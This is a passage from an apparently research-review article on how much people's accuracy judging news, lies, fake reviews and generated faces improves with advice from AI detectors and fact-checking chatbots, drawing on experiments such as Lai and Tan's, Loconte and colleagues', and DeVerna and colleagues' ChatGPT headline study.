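|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rates | 34% | 20% | 64.5% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| Same d′, no tendency either way | 58% | 42% | 61.7% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
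| Same d′, inclined to follow | 80% | 66% | 57.6% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Twice the d′, same reluctance | 42% | 15% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |

Readers who are more willing to follow the AI gain more when it improves, but they also lose more when it is bad. They gain about 7 points when its accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, and lose about as much compared with judging alone if its accuracy drops to 50%. Being better at telling good advice from bad helps at every level in the table, and it is the only change that makes a detector useful when it is no better than guessing. A platform that can't be sure how its detector performs on new material therefore takes a risk if it only persuades readers to trust the labels.

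People's willingness to follow AI advice seems much easier to change than their judgment of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of items. Between the first and last conditions, participants lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice for every point they gained in following correct advice. If they had agreed with the AI more often without judging its advice any better, they would have lost exactly one point for each point gained. Participants still became more accurate, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could have made them less accurate.

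### When people discard an accurate verdict

If people can't tell good advice from bad at all, R and W are equal, and the formula becomes very simple. Writing u for the common rate,

assisted accuracy = h + u(a − h)

With the AI's help, readers' accuracy moves a fixed fraction of the way from their unaided accuracy to the AI's. When the AI is much more accurate than they are, they miss out on further gains mostly because they follow it too rarely.

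Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 800 real reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by paid writers. They trained a simple word-based classifier on most of the reviews, and it reached 87% accuracy on the rest. Online workers, in groups of 80, then judged 20 reviews each, with a bonus for every correct answer. Without the classifier's help, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing.

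Workers who also saw the classifier's verdict reached 61.9% accuracy, and those who were also told that the classifier was about 87% accurate reached 74.6%. Showing the verdict alone closed 30% of the accuracy gap between workers who saw no verdict and the classifier, and showing both closed 65%. Workers would have scored about 87% if they had accepted every verdict. They followed correct verdicts more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed a verdict, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

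Workers responded more to being given an accuracy figure than to the figure itself. Lai and Tan falsely told some workers that the classifier was right only 50% of the time, and they still followed it more than workers who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan also told workers that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10. Many people apparently took any percentage as a recommendation until someone explained what it meant.

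Invented hotel reviews differ from false news in two important ways. The paid writers had never stayed at the hotels, so the classifier may have picked up on the lack of detail in their reviews. That clue is much less useful for detecting a false story about a real event. News readers can also draw on what they already know, whereas the workers had no knowledge of a stranger's hotel stay to draw on.

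In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) found that people made almost no use of an AI classifier. They collected 1,640 short statements about plans for the coming week, some honest and some written by people claiming another person's plan as their own. The classifier, which counted types of words, was 69% accurate on statements not used to train it. They asked 586 people to rate the statements on a scale from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. Some rated them without the classifier's score, some started from the score and could change it freely, and some could move it by at most 10 points out of 100.

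| Who decides | Accuracy | Lies recognised | Honest statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to change the score | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could change the classifier's score freely changed it so much that their judgements were about as accurate as without it. They mostly moved it towards "truthful", and further for lies than for honest statements. Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute this to truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest. Limiting the changes preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, but people's adjustments still didn't improve on it.

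People who could overrule the classifier did worse than it did when it was unsure, although that is where they might have been expected to help most. On the 180 statements with a score between 40% and 60%, the classifier was right 62% of the time and these people were right 55% of the time. However, the experiment was a hard test of advice, because it gave people no information about the classifier's accuracy and the statements described private plans that outsiders could hardly check.

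Telling people that the AI is accurate helps, but it doesn't remove their reluctance to call someone a liar. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged accounts of events such as car accidents with advice from an invented AI, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. When the AI called an account a lie, people's ratings averaged 19 points more trusting than the AI's score on a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, their ratings averaged only 5 points more suspicious.

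People's ratings also differed more from the AI's score when that score was more confident. This is partly because a score near either end of the scale leaves room to disagree in only one direction, but that can't explain why people resisted accusations so much more than reassurances. The better AI scored 0.90 and the worse one 0.54 on how well their ratings ranked lies above truths, where 0.5 is guessing. The people they advised scored 0.76 and 0.57, so about half of the difference between the two AIs carried over to people's judgements.

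This reluctance may not carry over to news. Readers in Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis leaned slightly towards doubt, whereas people judging a stranger's personal story lean strongly towards belief. Readers who doubt a headline also don't risk wrongly accusing someone in front of them. Judging posts by friends and family is more like the lie-detection experiments, and readers may resist a warning on such a post more than the same warning on an article from an unfamiliar website.

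### People with an AI compared with the AI alone

The largest collection of evidence on this question is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could combine results from tasks scored in different ways.

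People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with people alone.

Two tasks from the same experiment, on both of which the AI was 73% accurate, illustrate the pattern. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every verdict. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In the advice-taking formula, people who are equally likely to take correct and wrong advice (R = W) can never beat the more accurate of themselves alone and the AI alone, so the participants judging birds must have been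 able to tell when the AI was right. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they took at least 65% of its correct advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust an AI on it. If so, misinformation detectors would help least when readers are bad at spotting misinformation themselves and most need the help. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments differed in many other ways and their results varied widely.

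Whether it matters that readers with AI advice do worse than the AI alone depends on the alternative. A platform that could remove or downrank posts automatically has a reason to compare its readers with the detector alone. If readers will make up their own minds anyway, they should be compared with readers who get no advice, and on average the advice clearly helps. These averages come mostly from before modern chatbots, and researchers chose the tasks because people and AI could each do them alone.

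The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each item. In those conditions, the person and the AI together performed on average 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. In the conditions without this feedback, they performed 0.17 standard deviations worse. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study deliberately varied feedback, so the contrast is only suggestive. Ordinary readers are mostly like the participants without feedback, because they rarely find out whether a warning on a post was correct.

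### Why the most accurate detector may not be the best adviser

If people use advice on some items and ignore it on others, overall accuracy is the wrong target for a developer. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models this for a person who either accepts the AI's verdict or ignores it and solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the problem alone loses a further λ points for effort. This β is unrelated to the trust weight in Kong and colleagues' model.

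| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's verdict | 1 | −β |
| Solve it alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The person knows how confident the AI is and takes that confidence at face value. Accepting then pays off when

confidence ≥ h − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose a person is always right when working alone (h = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5. This person accepts verdicts with at least 75% confidence and earns half a point on every post solved alone. One detector is right on 90 of 100 posts but reaches 75% confidence on only 40, all of which it gets right. The person earns 40 points on those and 30 on the other 60, for a total of 70. A second detector is right on only 80 posts but reaches 75% confidence on 70, again getting all of them right. With this detector, the person earns 70 + 15 = 85 points. Its extra mistakes don't lower the score because they fall on posts that the person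 checks anyway.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise this payoff directly. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, the new linear classifier's accuracy was about 69%, compared with 86% for the standard one, yet the average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

The results were much weaker on the four real datasets Bansal and colleagues used, which covered credit, loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected payoff, which counts how much probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, rose in most cases, but the payoff from the decisions fell on all four datasets with both types of classifier. For hospital deaths, the linear classifier's expected payoff rose by 0.066 while the actual payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.765. The most accurate model need not be the best adviser, but this training method didn't produce a better adviser outside artificial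 data.

These experiments also had no human participants. They simulated a user who is perfectly rational, is equally good at every item and never combines the AI's verdict with their own impression. Real readers differ from this user most in how they treat effort. With 65% unaided accuracy, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, the simulated user would accept any verdict with a confidence of at least 50%, which for a choice between true and false means every verdict. But people in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled rejected about two thirds of the correct verdicts that contradicted them.

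## What happens when experimenters make the AI better or worse

The estimate that readers gain about a quarter of a detector's improvement comes from a formula and pooled uptake rates. A more direct test is to give people the same kind of task with a better or worse AI and compare how well they do. Few teams have done this, and only one of those covered here used news headlines. The others asked people to spot lies, AI-generated faces or machine-written text, and not all of their results carry over to news.

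### Headlines with right and wrong verdicts

In *Fact Checking Chatbot*, Lim and Perrault (2024) showed 527 residents of Singapore 16 headlines, most of them about COVID-19. Each headline appeared in a mock WhatsApp conversation with a fact-checking chatbot that labeled it true or false. Half of the headlines were false, and half of the labels were wrong by design.

Participants agreed with 71% of the correct verdicts and 53% of the wrong ones. Because the question was true-or-false, agreeing with a wrong verdict meant misjudging the headline. Participants therefore judged 71% of the correctly labelled headlines correctly but only 47% of the wrongly labelled ones, a difference of 24 points. At that rate, if a detector got 10 more headlines right in every 100, each reader would make 2.4 more correct judgements. The advice-taking formula predicts 2.5 for readers who are right 65% of the time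 unaided.

Such a close match is partly luck, because there were only 16 headlines and they differed in more than their verdicts. Lim and Perrault also had no group that judged the headlines without verdicts, so their experiment can't show whether the chatbot helped overall. The chatbot's verdicts were far less accurate than a platform would want to display, and people might follow a more accurate detector more closely.

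The chatbot attributed its verdicts to a government website, to the newspaper *The Straits Times*, to an AI system or to no source. Participants said they trusted the government most and AI least, yet they agreed with 68% of the verdicts attributed to AI and only 58% of those attributed to the government. Lim and Perrault suggest that many headlines had political undertones, and that people may have doubted a government checking claims about itself.

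Participants followed the AI more readily than the other sources, which made them more accurate when its verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On a four-point scale, participants' accuracy was 0.69 points higher for correctly labelled headlines than for wrongly labelled ones in the AI condition, compared with about 0.41 points on average in the other three conditions. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so these effects cancelled out and participants were about equally accurate whatever the source. Making verdicts more accurate may therefore help readers more when they believe the verdicts come from an AI than when they believe they come from one of the other sources.

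### Lies, faces and videos

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 Americans each read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. On the show, three contestants claim to be the same person, and the two impostors may lie when a panel questions them. Participants guessed who the real person was in each transcript. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. They then saw an AI's guesses and could change their own.

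The guesses came from GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. To vary the AI's accuracy, the team chose sets of five transcripts on which GPT-4 had been right once, twice or three times (20%, 40% or 60%). Only half of the participants learned this figure before deciding.

| AI accuracy | Did participants know it? | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change in points |
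|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

The best AI raised people's accuracy by about 10 points, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The worst AI made people less accurate than they had been alone, but only when they didn't know how bad it was. The other three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

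The final scores can't be compared directly because each AI came with its own transcripts, and those that GPT-4 mostly got wrong were harder for people too. The change from people's own starting level is a fairer comparison. Without disclosure, the change rose from −4.6 to +10.4 points as the AI's accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, or 0.38 points for each point of AI accuracy. With disclosure, it rose by 0.26 points for each point of AI accuracy. The formula predicts 0.29 for people who are right 35% of the time alone. Each set had only five transcripts, so different transcripts could have changed these figures considerably.

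A better AI made much less difference in an experiment with faces. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people to tell photographs of real faces from faces made by six image generators. Participants first judged 18 faces without help and were right about 56% of the time. They then judged 18 more with an AI's verdict above each picture. Some saw verdicts from a real detector that was right 60% of the time. Others saw verdicts the team had made up to be right 90% or 10% of the time, with about 50 people at each level.

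People who didn't know the AI's accuracy were right 60.4% of the time with an AI that was 60% accurate and 63.2% of the time with one that was 90% accurate. Among people who were told the AI's true accuracy, the figures were 59.6% and 65.2%. People were therefore about 3 to 6 points more accurate with an AI that was 30 points more accurate. Individual scores varied so much that a difference of 2 or 3 points between groups of 50 could easily be due to chance.

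Loconte and colleagues had people judge accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines with advice from an AI that was either 54% or 89% accurate. Participants knew their AI's accuracy. Those with the better AI were more accurate, but the gap between the two groups was about half the gap between the AIs. Neither group did better than its AI alone. People with the better AI did clearly worse than it, while the difference for the worse AI could be due to chance. No group judged the accounts without advice, so we can't tell from this experiment how much either AI helped.

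The table below expresses these results as points gained by people for each point gained by the AI.

| Task | Change in the AI | Did people know its accuracy? | Change in people's results | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Wrong verdict to right verdict | No | 47% to 71% | 0.24 |
| Game-show lies | 20% to 60% | No | −4.6 to +10.4 points* | 0.38 |
| Game-show lies | 20% to 60% | Yes | −0.4 to +10.0 points* | 0.26 |
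| Generated faces | 60% to 90% | No | 60.4% to 63.2% | 0.09 |
| Generated faces | 60% to 90% | Yes | 59.6% to 65.2% | 0.19 |
| Lies in personal accounts | 0.54 to 0.90† | Yes | 0.57 to 0.76† | 0.53 |

*Change from people's own accuracy before advice. †How well the scores rank lies above truths, where 0.5 is guessing.

The formula predicts a gain between 0.25 and 0.29 for all these tasks. Some measured gains fall below that range and others above it, so 0.25 is a reasonable middle estimate, but a particular detector could easily give its readers half or twice that gain.

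A well-known experiment on deepfake videos fits the formula less well, though it tested only one detector. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), summarising work by Groh and colleagues, reports that people alone were right 66% of the time and the detector 65%. When 9,492 participants could revise their answers after seeing the detector's estimate for each video, they were right 73% of the time. If the detector was also right 65% of the time on the videos they saw, the formula predicts 69%. People can therefore judge better with help from a detector that is no more accurate than they are, as long as it makes different mistakes and they can sometimes tell when it is right.

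### Why the share varies

Some of the variation comes from how people give their answers. When people must choose between true and false, a little extra doubt about their choice doesn't change their answer. Participants in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues answered with a slider, so even a small shift toward the AI's verdict could improve how well their ratings ranked lies above truths.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured such partial shifts. They asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate what percentage of each of 30 Japanese news articles a human had written, with an older language model, GPT-2, having written the rest. The task was about who wrote the text and not whether it was true. After a first estimate, each student saw one from GPT-4 or from a fellow student and could revise their own. The final estimate is then

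final estimate = own estimate + w × (advice − own estimate)

where w is the weight that the student gives to the advice. On average, w was 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for fellow students. If GPT-4's estimate moved 10 points closer to the truth and the weight stayed the same, the final estimate would therefore move about 6 points closer. That is far more than a quarter, but readers who have to decide whether to share a story can't share 60% of it.

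Advice from GPT-4 and advice from students were almost equally good, averaging 0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time would score 0.60. Fu and Hanaki found that the quality of each piece of advice predicted improvement much better than its source did. Good advice helped most when it came from GPT-4, because students gave GPT-4's advice more weight. Poor advice was less likely to help when it came from GPT-4 than when it came from a student. Lim and Perrault found the same pattern with headlines.

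The correlation between an AI's accuracy and its users' accuracy can also overstate the effect of improving the AI. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 people predict whether defendants would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. Each person saw a different random sample of 50 cases, so the AI was more accurate for some people than for others. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. But a sample on which the AI does well probably contains easy cases, which people would also judge well without it, and the analysis left out the group that had no AI.

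Comparing the groups with and without an AI avoids this problem. When predicting reoffending, the AI was right about 69% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone. People who saw its predictions did no better than those who didn't. When predicting income, the AI was right 84% of the time, and seeing its predictions clearly helped people. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than the AI.

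The size of the gain probably carries over fairly well to news. It depends mainly on what people do when a verdict contradicts them, and the result for headlines is in the middle of the others. The gain could still differ, though, because Bhattacharya and colleagues chose an old game show so that participants would have no strong beliefs about the answers. News readers often have such beliefs and may reject a correct verdict because it doesn't suit their political side.

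Participants in the lie and face experiments also knew they were looking for lies or fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* reports that people who weren't looking for deepfakes judged videos with 51% accuracy, 15 points lower than the people in the experiment by Groh and colleagues. Someone scrolling through a feed is more like the people who weren't looking. A warning might help such a reader just by prompting a closer look, but the lie and face experiments couldn't measure that effect because their participants were already looking closely.

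### When people notice that an AI is poor

In the game-show experiment, participants who hadn't been told the AI's accuracy didn't work it out from its answers. They adopted the AI's guess on 22% of transcripts when the AI was right 20% of the time, and on 25% when it was right 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody told them which guesses were correct, and the transcripts gave them little to check the AI against.

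People judging faces did notice when the AI was very bad. Participants whose AI was right only 10% of the time judged correctly 56.6% of the time, about the same as people without an AI. If they had followed its verdicts as readily as other participants followed the AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have fallen to about 47%.

Boyd and colleagues instead point to how often participants agreed with the AI, which was 48% of the time with the 10% AI and 63% with the 90% AI. This is weaker evidence, because agreement falls when an AI gets worse even if everyone ignores it. People who ignored every verdict would have agreed with about 45% of the 10% AI's verdicts and 55% of the 90% AI's. Participants probably realised the 10% AI was often wrong because two of the six generators made faces that at least 90% of people recognised as fake, so calling those faces real was an obvious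 mistake.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people adjusted to the AI's quality only when they learned the correct answers. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the team had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. Participants could rarely catch its mistakes, since people in a separate test had got only 47% of the 30 questions right.

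When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Participants tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. Jones and colleagues also tested one-line hints that gave the chatbot's answer. These hints resemble warning labels more than conversations do. They persuaded people much less than conversations did, but people accepted wrong hints about as readily as right ones.

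A respected source can make poor advice even harder to notice. In a follow-up experiment in 2025, Fu and Hanaki gave some students advice from university linguists. The linguists' estimates averaged 0.69, worse than those of GPT-4 or the students' own peers, yet students gave them a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for peers. (Fu and Hanaki had not paid the linguists for accuracy, so the scores may understate what they can do.)

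News readers seldom find out whether a detector was right, and false stories are rarely as obvious as the worst generated faces. So if a detector becomes less accurate, for example because a new video generator has appeared, most readers will probably keep following it.

### Resistance to confident accusations

Making an AI more accurate does less to overcome people's reluctance to call someone a liar than to overcome their other doubts. In an experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people rated accounts the AI called lies as more truthful than the AI did, by 22 points on a 100-point scale when the AI was 54% accurate and 17 points when it was 89% accurate. They rated accounts the AI called true as less truthful than the AI did, by 8 points with the less accurate AI and 3 points with the more accurate one. The gap was therefore about two thirds smaller with the more accurate AI when it called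 an account true, but only about a fifth smaller when it called one a lie.

People resisted the accurate AI's accusations more when it was more confident, although Loconte and colleagues had expected the opposite. People also disagreed most with the most confident verdicts of the AI that was right 54% of the time, which was sensible because such an AI has no good reason to be very confident. But resisting the AI that was right 89% of the time made their judgments less accurate. The combined effect of accuracy and confidence is less certain than the resistance itself, because it disappeared when the team included the participants it had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

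One explanation is that people overrate their own ability. Participants compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Those with the 89% AI averaged 5.95, slightly above the midpoint, although earlier research has found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance. People who rated themselves higher also tended to depart further from the AI's scores, but the correlation was modest (0.34).

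Another explanation is that people fear the social consequences of falsely accusing someone of lying. The face experiment suggests that this isn't the only reason, because people there also followed "authentic" verdicts more than "synthetic" ones, even though calling a picture synthetic accuses nobody of lying. People may resist any verdict that contradicts their normal assumption that what they see is real.

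For news, the best available evidence shows no greater resistance to "false" verdicts than to "true" ones. In Lim and Perrault's experiment, participants agreed with 63% of "false" verdicts and 61% of "true" ones, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these experiments tested warnings on posts by friends.

People may also accept a lie detector's accusation more readily when they have asked for its verdict. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some participants could choose whether to see the detector's verdict and others saw it automatically. Those who asked for the verdict followed accusations more often. They may have trusted the detector more to begin with, but readers who ask a chatbot to check a post are also choosing to see a verdict.

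### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Stating an AI's accuracy seems to matter mainly when the figure differs from what people expect. Participants in the game-show experiment expected the AI to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever AI they had. When they learned that it was right on only one or two, they adopted its guesses less often (14% of the time instead of 22% for the worst AI, and 17% instead of 24% for the middle one). The best AI was right on three, as they expected, and learning this made little difference to how often they used it.

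In that experiment, disclosure reduced the gain per point from 0.38 to 0.26 because it protected people from the worst AI and left the benefit of the best one unchanged, which narrowed the gap between them. A platform should therefore not judge a display by how strongly readers respond to improvements in the detector, since readers who follow everything the detector says respond most strongly.

The results for faces point the same way, though the differences are small. Truthfully telling people that the AI was right 60% of the time hardly changed how often they agreed with it. Truthfully telling them that it was right 90% of the time raised agreement from 63% to 65% and their own accuracy from 63.2% to 65.2%. Boyd and colleagues also lied to some participants about the AI's accuracy. People who believed that the 60% AI was right 90% of the time agreed with it slightly more, and people who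 believed that the 90% AI was right 60% of the time agreed with it slightly less. The true accuracy still appeared to matter more than the stated one.

Lai and Tan's hotel review study is partly an exception, because workers took even a false accuracy figure of 50% as a recommendation until the researchers also gave it as a count. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave both a count ("one of the five sets") and a percentage (20%), and their participants understood this as a warning. Platforms should probably give both too.

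Even when people understand a figure for the AI's accuracy, it is useful only if they compare it with their own accuracy, which most people seem to misjudge. Participants in the game-show experiment were about 60% confident in their guesses but were right only about 35% of the time. Those who knew that their AI was right on three of the five transcripts reached 46% accuracy, but would have reached 60% by accepting every guess it made. Telling readers how often people judge such items correctly on their own might help as much as telling them about the detector, but none of these experiments tried it.

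Bhattacharya and colleagues could also state exactly how many of the five guesses in front of a participant were right, but a platform knows only how its detector performed on earlier posts. If the detector does worse on new posts, readers who trust the old accuracy figure may follow the detector more than if they had seen no figure.

A true accuracy figure can also mislead when false posts are rare, because a detector that is right on 90% of posts can then be wrong in most of its warnings. Readers who see "90% accurate" beside a warning will naturally assume that the post is probably false. The more useful figure is the share of recent warnings that fact-checkers confirmed, such as "about 2 in 10 of these warnings are correct". If that share is so low that a platform would not want to publish it, the platform should raise the detector's threshold before showing the warnings.

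## Fact-checks of news by language models

People usually judged better with a more accurate AI in the experiments that deliberately set its accuracy. The best-known study of a language model checking news, by DeVerna and colleagues, seems to contradict this. ChatGPT caught 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't improve readers' discernment. In a later experiment with a newer chatbot, people's trust in headlines changed a lot. The newer chatbot was more accurate, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

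### An experiment in which ChatGPT didn't help

The 2,159 participants saw the same 40 political headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. Twenty were true stories from outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News, and twenty were false stories taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half Republicans. Separate groups answered the questions about belief and about sharing.

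Each group had four conditions. Participants saw only the headlines, saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, could click a button to reveal that answer, or saw a fact-check written by a person. DeVerna and colleagues had collected ChatGPT's answers in January 2023 from a version of GPT-3.5 without web search, asking once per headline whether the claim was likely to be true. The table shows how discernment changed compared with seeing only the headlines.

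| Fact-check | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human, always shown | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

None of the four changes with ChatGPT differs significantly from zero. For belief when the answers were always shown, the 95% confidence interval is −10.0 to +0.9 points, so a useful gain is unlikely. People without fact-checks had a discernment of about 39 points, meaning they judged about 70% of the headlines correctly. Human fact-checks raised that share to about 79%.

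The human fact-checks had several advantages over the AI ones besides being written by people. All of them were correct, began by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, and said whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues also added the human fact-checks at reviewers' request and tested them about a year after the other conditions. The comparison therefore shows that good fact-checks could help people with these headlines. It doesn't show that people listen to humans more than to AI.

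Distrust of AI is unlikely to explain the results in the ChatGPT conditions, where participants knew that ChatGPT had written the answers. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments in which 3,978 people read fact-checks described as either human or AI-assisted. The fact-checks described as AI-assisted still improved discernment.

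### What the 90% figure leaves out

The 90% figure is ChatGPT's recall on false headlines. It doesn't measure performance on true headlines, of which ChatGPT confirmed just 15%. Three members of the team sorted ChatGPT's answers into true, unsure and false. The table shows how many headlines received each verdict and how participants' belief changed when they saw it.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) |
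|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.9 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75* |
| False | True | 0 | none |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12* |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 |

*Statistically significant in the main analysis. The changes without an asterisk come from a model that adjusts for age and education.

ChatGPT judged 21 of the 40 headlines correctly (52.5%), well below the 70% that people got right without help. It would do even worse on ordinary news. If 5% of stories were false and ChatGPT judged true and false stories as it did in this test, it would be right about only around 19% of stories. About four in five of the stories it called false would be true.

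ChatGPT's answers still contained more information than readers took from them. Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true. A reader who believed every headline unless ChatGPT called it false would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. Participants could not have known this, and the rule might fail elsewhere. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so ChatGPT may have been unsure about them because it had no information about the events. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". If the false headlines had been equally recent, ChatGPT might have been unsure about those too.

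Weighted by the number of headlines, two kinds of verdict account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. Belief fell by 12.75 points for true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false, and rose by 9.12 points for false headlines on which it gave an unsure answer. Unsure answers also made participants 9.77 points more willing to share false headlines, but participants became 11.09 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT labeled true.

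The rise after an unsure answer may come from the answer's wording. These answers often began with a statement that the claim was possible, followed by one that ChatGPT had no information about it, and some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. But ChatGPT gave an unsure answer for only two false headlines, so the result could be particular to those two stories.

Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false didn't fall, which is harder to explain. It rose slightly, and the rise was statistically significant in one supplementary analysis but not in the main analysis. Poor accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the human fact-checks were always right and also left belief in false headlines largely unchanged. Almost all of their benefit came from raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points.

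Fact-checks usually reduce belief in false headlines. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels lowered belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. Something about the participants or the headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment may therefore have weakened the effect.

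The attention check is one possible cause. DeVerna and colleagues excluded participants who didn't answer "Yes" to an invented headline about the sky being yellow. In every group with a recorded failure rate, at least half of the participants failed. But anyone who answered "Yes" to every headline would have passed, and including such people would make any fact-check look less effective than it is. The researchers don't report how many there were.

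### People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers

Participants who could reveal ChatGPT's answers did so for slightly more than half of the headlines, and equally often for true and false ones. About half of these participants opened an average of 37 out of 40 answers, while the rest opened only seven or eight.

When ChatGPT correctly labeled a false headline as false, people who opened its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the answer closed. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share a headline, regardless of ChatGPT's verdict. The answers may not have caused these differences, because people chose whether to open them.

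Participants chose which answers to open, so these differences don't show that the answers caused the beliefs. Some may have opened answers mainly about headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation. People who open every answer may also be more inclined to believe and share news than people who open few.

Nearly all of the 29-point difference in belief in false headlines must reflect who opened the answers and when, rather than an effect of opening them. Participants with the button opened about 54% of the answers. If opening an answer had raised belief by 29 points, their belief in false headlines would have been about 16 points higher than that of people randomly assigned to see no answers. The actual difference was about half a point.

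The same problem affects any study of people who ask a chatbot about a post on social media. If they believe the post more than other readers do, the chatbot's answer may not be the reason. Discernment also stayed the same when people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers.

### A newer chatbot that changed people's trust

He and colleagues found much larger effects with their chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Their 705 American participants first rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, from 1 (completely distrust) to 5 (completely trust). They then asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again. The headlines came from a set of 132, half of them false, that news outlets or fact-checkers had published in the previous six months.

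The team built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot. Each was instructed to reflect its side's principles and searched only that side's news outlets, but both were also supposed to cite fact-checking sites where possible. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, with four headlines for each version. In the second, 293 people each chose one version and used it for all eight headlines.

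The two versions correctly labelled 85 to 91% of false headlines and 80 to 91% of true ones. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
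| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

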